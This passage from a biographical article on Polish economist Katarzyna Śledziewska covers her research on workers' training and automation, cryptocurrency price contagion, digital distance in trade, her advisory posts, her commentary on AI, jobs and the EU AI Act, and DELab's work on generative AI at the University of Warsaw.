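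Even a firm link between fear and training would not prove that one causes the other. In a hypothetical group, 50 of 100 young workers and 20 of 100 older workers fear losing their jobs. Whether or not they are afraid, 80% of the young workers and 50% of the older ones want training. Then 50 of the 70 fearful workers want it, or 71%, compared with 80 of the 130 others, or 62%. Fear has no effect here. The fearful workers are more likely to want training because a larger share of them are young.

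A regression that includes age can account for that difference, but not for things the survey did not measure, such as ambition or having an employer who often talks about new technology and also pays for courses. The effect may also run the other way, since attending a software course may make a worker more aware of what software can replace. People who say they would train also do not always sign up.

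Researchers can isolate the effect of a belief by changing it at random. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) told some respondents in an online survey how automatable their occupation was. This made them more willing to train. The result supports the idea that a sense of personal risk can motivate people, although information about an occupation is not the same as fear. The Central European survey could also provide better evidence, because 6,118 of its respondents were surveyed again in late 2022. If both rounds included questions about automation and training, researchers could check whether fear came first.

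DELab UW's *Training Motivations in the Digital Economy*, a report on workers in six EU countries, mainly finds that people who have trained recently are more likely to train again. Past training may influence the decision to train more than fear does. DELab's researchers attribute the pattern to a "learning mindset". But some employers offer courses every year and others never do, which would produce the same pattern even if workers had identical attitudes. The cause matters because an employer can more easily pay for a course or allow time for it than change someone's outlook. DELab UW recommends creating workplaces that encourage learning and removing individual and structural barriers.

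### Cryptocurrency prices and digital distance

Śledziewska's most cited article on EconPapers is about cryptocurrencies and has little to do with trade or work. It appeared in the *International Review of Financial Analysis* in 2019, soon after the boom and crash of 2017–2018. She, Zięba and Kokoszczyński asked whether Bitcoin was the most influential cryptocurrency, meaning the one whose price shocks spread most to the others. This matters to investors because holding ten cryptocurrencies gives little protection if all of them fall whenever one does. The three had published a working paper the year before on whether demand shocks in Bitcoin were contagious.

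She returned to trade in 2025 with *Handel międzynarodowy 4.0* (International Trade 4.0), a book she wrote alone. DELab UW translates its subtitle as "Determinants of Economic Cooperation in the Age of AI". The book uses the idea of a "digital distance" to treat differences in countries' digital development as a cost of trade. For example, a car factory may expect its suppliers to receive orders and report stock automatically. If a supplier abroad still uses emailed spreadsheets, someone has to retype the orders and correct the mistakes, or the supplier has to buy a new system before it can compete for the contract. Either adds to the cost of trade, much as a longer journey would.

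In a gravity model, the cost would be one more term, −b₄G, where G is the gap between two countries on some measure of digital development. If b₄ were 0.1 and the gap 2 points, trade would be about 18% lower than without the gap (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). Śledziewska and Brodzicki had earlier treated the technology gap in much the same way.

The effect of digital distance on trade is hard to measure. Rich countries are usually more digital than poor ones, so the digital gap between two countries largely overlaps with their income gap. Their level of digital development also matters. Two countries whose firms both work on paper have a digital distance of zero, but their trade may still be slow and expensive.

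## Advisory roles and public statements on AI

Śledziewska has sat on advisory bodies at Polish ministries since 2017, the year after she became managing director of DELab. She also often comments on AI in the press and on the radio, mostly in connection with jobs, public spending, European regulation and universities.

### Advisory posts

The CV that DELab UW publishes lists about ten councils and expert groups. These are the ones closest to public policy.

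| Body | Her membership | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council for Digital Affairs, Ministry of Digital Affairs | 2017–2019 | Gives the minister opinions on digital policy |
| Council of the Polish Economic Institute | Since 2019 | Advises a state think tank that produces economic analysis |
| Team for the higher-education development strategy, Ministry of Science and Higher Education | 2025 | Works on the ministry's strategy for universities |
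| Task force on gender equality, Ministry of Digital Affairs | Since 2025 | Promotes equality among technology specialists and in "professions of the future" |
| Sectoral Council for Competences in retail and e-commerce, Polish Agency for Enterprise Development | Since November 2025 | Identifies the skills that employers in the sector need |

Outside Poland, she chaired the 2016 task force that reviewed the work of Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels.

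The last two appointments in the table follow from her research. She joined the retail council after DELab's study of AI skills in small shops, and she had worked on women's employment since the pandemic. She and Włoch wrote a report in 2020 on women in the labour market during the economic crisis, and a second, with two colleagues, followed in 2021. That year she also led a study of women's attitudes to the digital labour market for Future Collars, which sells online programming courses. The company has a commercial interest in the finding that women need digital skills, though that does not make the finding wrong.

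Her effect on policy is much harder to determine. DELab UW's English-language profile of her, *Catherine Sledziewska*, describes her reports and expert opinions as "used in designing digital strategies and public policies", but gives no example. Her membership of a council shows that a minister or an institute wanted her advice, but the minister can ignore it. Councils also tend to issue joint opinions, so even when a government adopts one, the idea is hard to trace to a single member.

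### Jobs

In January 2024 the magazine *Teraz Polska* published a piece with Śledziewska about how AI, including ChatGPT, would change work, under the headline "Let's be honest: we know nothing."

She had sounded more certain four years earlier. In *Future? Liberation through knowledge*, a 2020 interview with Maciej Chojnowski, she and Włoch expected new technology to polarise the labour market further, with very well-paid, highly skilled people at one end and poorly paid "replaceable employees" at the other. In autumn 2024 she again made a definite prediction, telling the Polish Press Agency (PAP) that AI would quickly replace routine mental work. Radio Kielce carried the interview.

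The prediction and the headline are compatible if one is about tasks and the other about jobs. If ten accountants prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a year and AI lets each of them do twice as many, five could do the same work. But if the firm cuts its prices and attracts twice as many customers, it still needs all ten. AI has taken over the same tasks in both cases, but the effect on employment depends on demand, which is much harder to forecast. *AI na polskim rynku pracy* (AI in the Polish Labour Market; Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki, 2024), published by the institute on whose council Śledziewska sits, makes a similar distinction. It treats an occupation's exposure to AI as both an opportunity and a risk, not as a count of lost jobs.

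Some evidence from her own centre counts against the forecast of polarisation. In a study of manufacturing in the EU's Central and Eastern European members, summarised on DELab UW's news page, researchers found that as the number of robots per worker rose, employment shrank in routine, middle-skilled occupations and grew in less routine, highly skilled ones. Polarisation also requires growth in low-skilled occupations, where the effect was insignificant. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence that robots directly polarise the labour market. The study weakens the 2020 forecast but does not refute it, because industrial robots are a poor guide to what language models will do in offices.

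The PAP interview's focus on *routine* mental work is also narrower than that of her December 2023 chapter, which included the tasks of highly skilled workers. In October 2025 she returned to this group, commenting in the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* on AI and the work of specialists and managers. Two of her 2023 conference papers were about middle managers, and one described AI's impact on them as "ambivalent".

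Her main remedy is training. She told PAP that the government had to help workers improve their present skills and learn different work, in the public sector as well as in business. But in her survey research, people who had trained before were more willing to train again, so a programme open to everyone may mostly reach those who would have managed without it. She and Włoch discussed the connection between training and inequality in "Reskilling as a Response to Automation", a paper they presented in Amsterdam in May 2025.

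Between 2023 and 2024 she also led "AGI Impact", a podcast project about AI and the labour market. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

### Public money and national priorities

Śledziewska gave the PAP interview shortly before Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, was due to present a draft of Poland's first national digitalisation strategy. She said that Poland urgently needed a shared vision of its digital future and clear national priorities for AI. She thought AI could help tackle the climate crisis, speed up economic growth and improve public services. But she said automation did not always deliver what was promised, and cited DELab's retail research as evidence.

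Her main warning was that if the state introduced AI on a large scale too quickly, without research, tests and consultation, it could waste public funds and violate citizens' rights. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI tool to check a million claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. If the tool catches every fraud but wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims, it flags 19,900 honest claims, about four out of five of all those flagged. Staff then spend most of their time investigating honest claimants, some of whom may have their payments stopped in the meantime. A trial on a few thousand past claims would reveal the problem before the office bought the system.

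She also worried that if the money went only to large global technology companies, public spending would further concentrate power over AI. She wanted the state to tie its investment to accountability, skills and labour standards, and to involve civil society, trade unions and local communities in setting the conditions.

She cited Poland's entry into the EU, which she had studied for much of her career, as a model for cooperation between ministries. The comparison is useful but limited, because nobody outside the government sets the content of a digital strategy or can refuse Poland anything if it falls behind. During accession, the ministries had to adopt existing EU law, and the European Commission checked whether they had.

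Śledziewska's priorities include better public services, protection from discrimination, support for small firms, training, and the effects of automation on work, especially in public administration. A minister with a fixed budget would have to decide which of these to fund first. Testing also leaves people without a useful service while officials evaluate it. That delay is easier to justify for a fraud detector, which can do serious harm, than for software that transcribes meetings.

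### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, though most of its rules were due to apply later. On 24 October, PAP's science service published an interview with Śledziewska, with a headline that presented the act as protection against manipulation by AI.

Two parts of the law deal with this. One is a ban on harmful manipulation, which the European Commission lists among the act's prohibited practices. It covers only techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot designed to keep an indebted gambler betting might fall under it, but one that steers a customer towards a more expensive phone probably would not. The other part covers transparency, so that people know when they are talking to a machine, and requires providers of generative AI to make its output identifiable.

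Much of this had not yet taken effect when she spoke. The ban took effect in February 2025. The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Poland's own law on AI systems came into force nine days later, according to Sekurak, a Polish cybersecurity outlet. Some systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add technical marking to their output.

The government's gov.pl slides on the draft Polish law, *Wdrożenie AI Act* (Implementing the AI Act), describe a new commission for the development and safety of AI and an advisory social council with members from non-governmental organisations, trade unions and business. The council resembles the kind of participation Śledziewska asked for in the PAP interview, but this is not evidence that she influenced the draft, because Polish governments routinely consult unions and employers on legislation.

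On 17 November 2025 she took part in a debate organised by *Res Publica* on Europe's position in the global AI race. One question was whether the AI Act would make people safer or entrench Europe's dependence on the United States. The act could entrench dependence because fixed compliance costs are easier for large American firms to bear than for their smaller European competitors. A cost of 50,000 euros is 5% of revenue for a start-up that earns a million a year, but negligible for a company that earns ten billion. But the act also applies to American companies that sell in the EU, and its strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to the developers of the most powerful ones, few of whom are European. Start-ups also benefit from having one set of rules across the EU instead of 27.

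Śledziewska's earlier work gives reasons to take both arguments seriously. In the 2018 geo-blocking paper, she and her co-authors thought that more legal requirements would discourage small firms from selling abroad. In 2024, she feared that public money would strengthen global technology companies, a concern closer to the case for regulation.

### Generative AI at universities

Śledziewska has had more opportunity to act on her views at universities, where she is a manager as well as a commentator. After ChatGPT appeared, DELab began a series of debates on AI in education. When it announced the first, DELab stated that the university "must prepare for a revolution in teaching and research".

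The centre then surveyed people at the University of Warsaw about how they were using the technology. The survey opened in March 2024 and received almost 2,000 completed questionnaires in four months, according to DELab UW. The analysis covers 1,778 students, doctoral candidates and academic staff. Participation was voluntary, so people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented, and the survey is better for learning how people use these tools than for estimating how many do.

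The resulting report, DELab UW's *Generative AI at the University of Warsaw* (2024), came with advice for staff and students to check their faculty's rules, verify what a tool produces and record how they used it. They must not enter confidential or personal data, such as names, student numbers or national identity numbers. DELab UW's *Best Practices* adds that coursework, exams, lecture presentations and articles are protected too, so a lecturer who wants help with marking should not simply paste a student's essay into a public chatbot. Anyone unsure about a tool's privacy policy should assume that the tool may share whatever they enter.

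Śledziewska chaired the organising committee of an international conference on generative AI in higher education, which DELab held on 29 and 30 May 2025. The science ministry was a partner and helped to fund the event, which cost 120,000 złoty. Neil Selwyn of Monash University, who studies digital technology in education, gave the opening lecture. He then debated with Peter Kahn of the University of Manchester and Zygmunt Lalak, the University of Warsaw's vice-rector for research, under the title "The Fix or the Break?", according to CWiD UW, a centre at the University of Warsaw. Włoch moderated the debate.

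Before the conference, students presented their demands at a hearing, and university leaders and ministry officials later discussed them in panels. DELab UW's account of the event acknowledges that the conclusions "were not always comfortable" and showed where universities were failing to respond to the technology. Speakers agreed that AI should support teachers, not replace them. They also discussed unequal access to the tools and the risk that researchers would reproduce a model's errors.

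Later that year, Śledziewska and Włoch developed these discussions into a report, *GenAI in Higher Education*, which offers universities "a language and analytical framework" rather than ready-made solutions. They mainly recommend that universities shape their use of AI to suit their academic missions. In presenting the report, DELab UW treats generative AI as part of a university's infrastructure and organisational culture, rather than something each lecturer adds when needed. This approach would make university management responsible for access, training and data protection.

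The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, puts more weight on formal policy. According to *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*, Media & Learning's summary of a recent OECD report, 95% of British undergraduates and about 90% of German students were using generative AI by 2025/26. In a 2025 UNESCO survey, only 19% of higher-education institutions worldwide had a formal AI policy. These figures cover different groups of universities, but they suggest that many students are working without clear rules. A framework for discussion does not specify what a student may do in a particular essay. Warsaw already had its 2024 guidance when Śledziewska and Włoch wrote their report, but a university without such guidance would probably need basic rules first.

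She has since continued the discussion in the media, including on a Radio TOK FM programme in November 2025. The programme's title was the question of who needs universities when there is AI, and who needs AI when there are universities. In 2024 she also led a university project to develop a method for using generative AI in systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for and assess all the relevant studies on a question.

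### Awards

Śledziewska received the Professor Remigiusz Kaszubski prize in 2023 for her research and teaching on digital transformation, particularly in the labour market and education. *Gospodarka cyfrowa*, her 2020 book with Włoch, came third in the category for the best book spreading economic knowledge in the 2021 Economicus competition, run by the newspaper *Dziennik Gazeta Prawna*. In 2018 she won the education category of Digital Shapers, an award for leaders in digitalisation and new technology in Poland.
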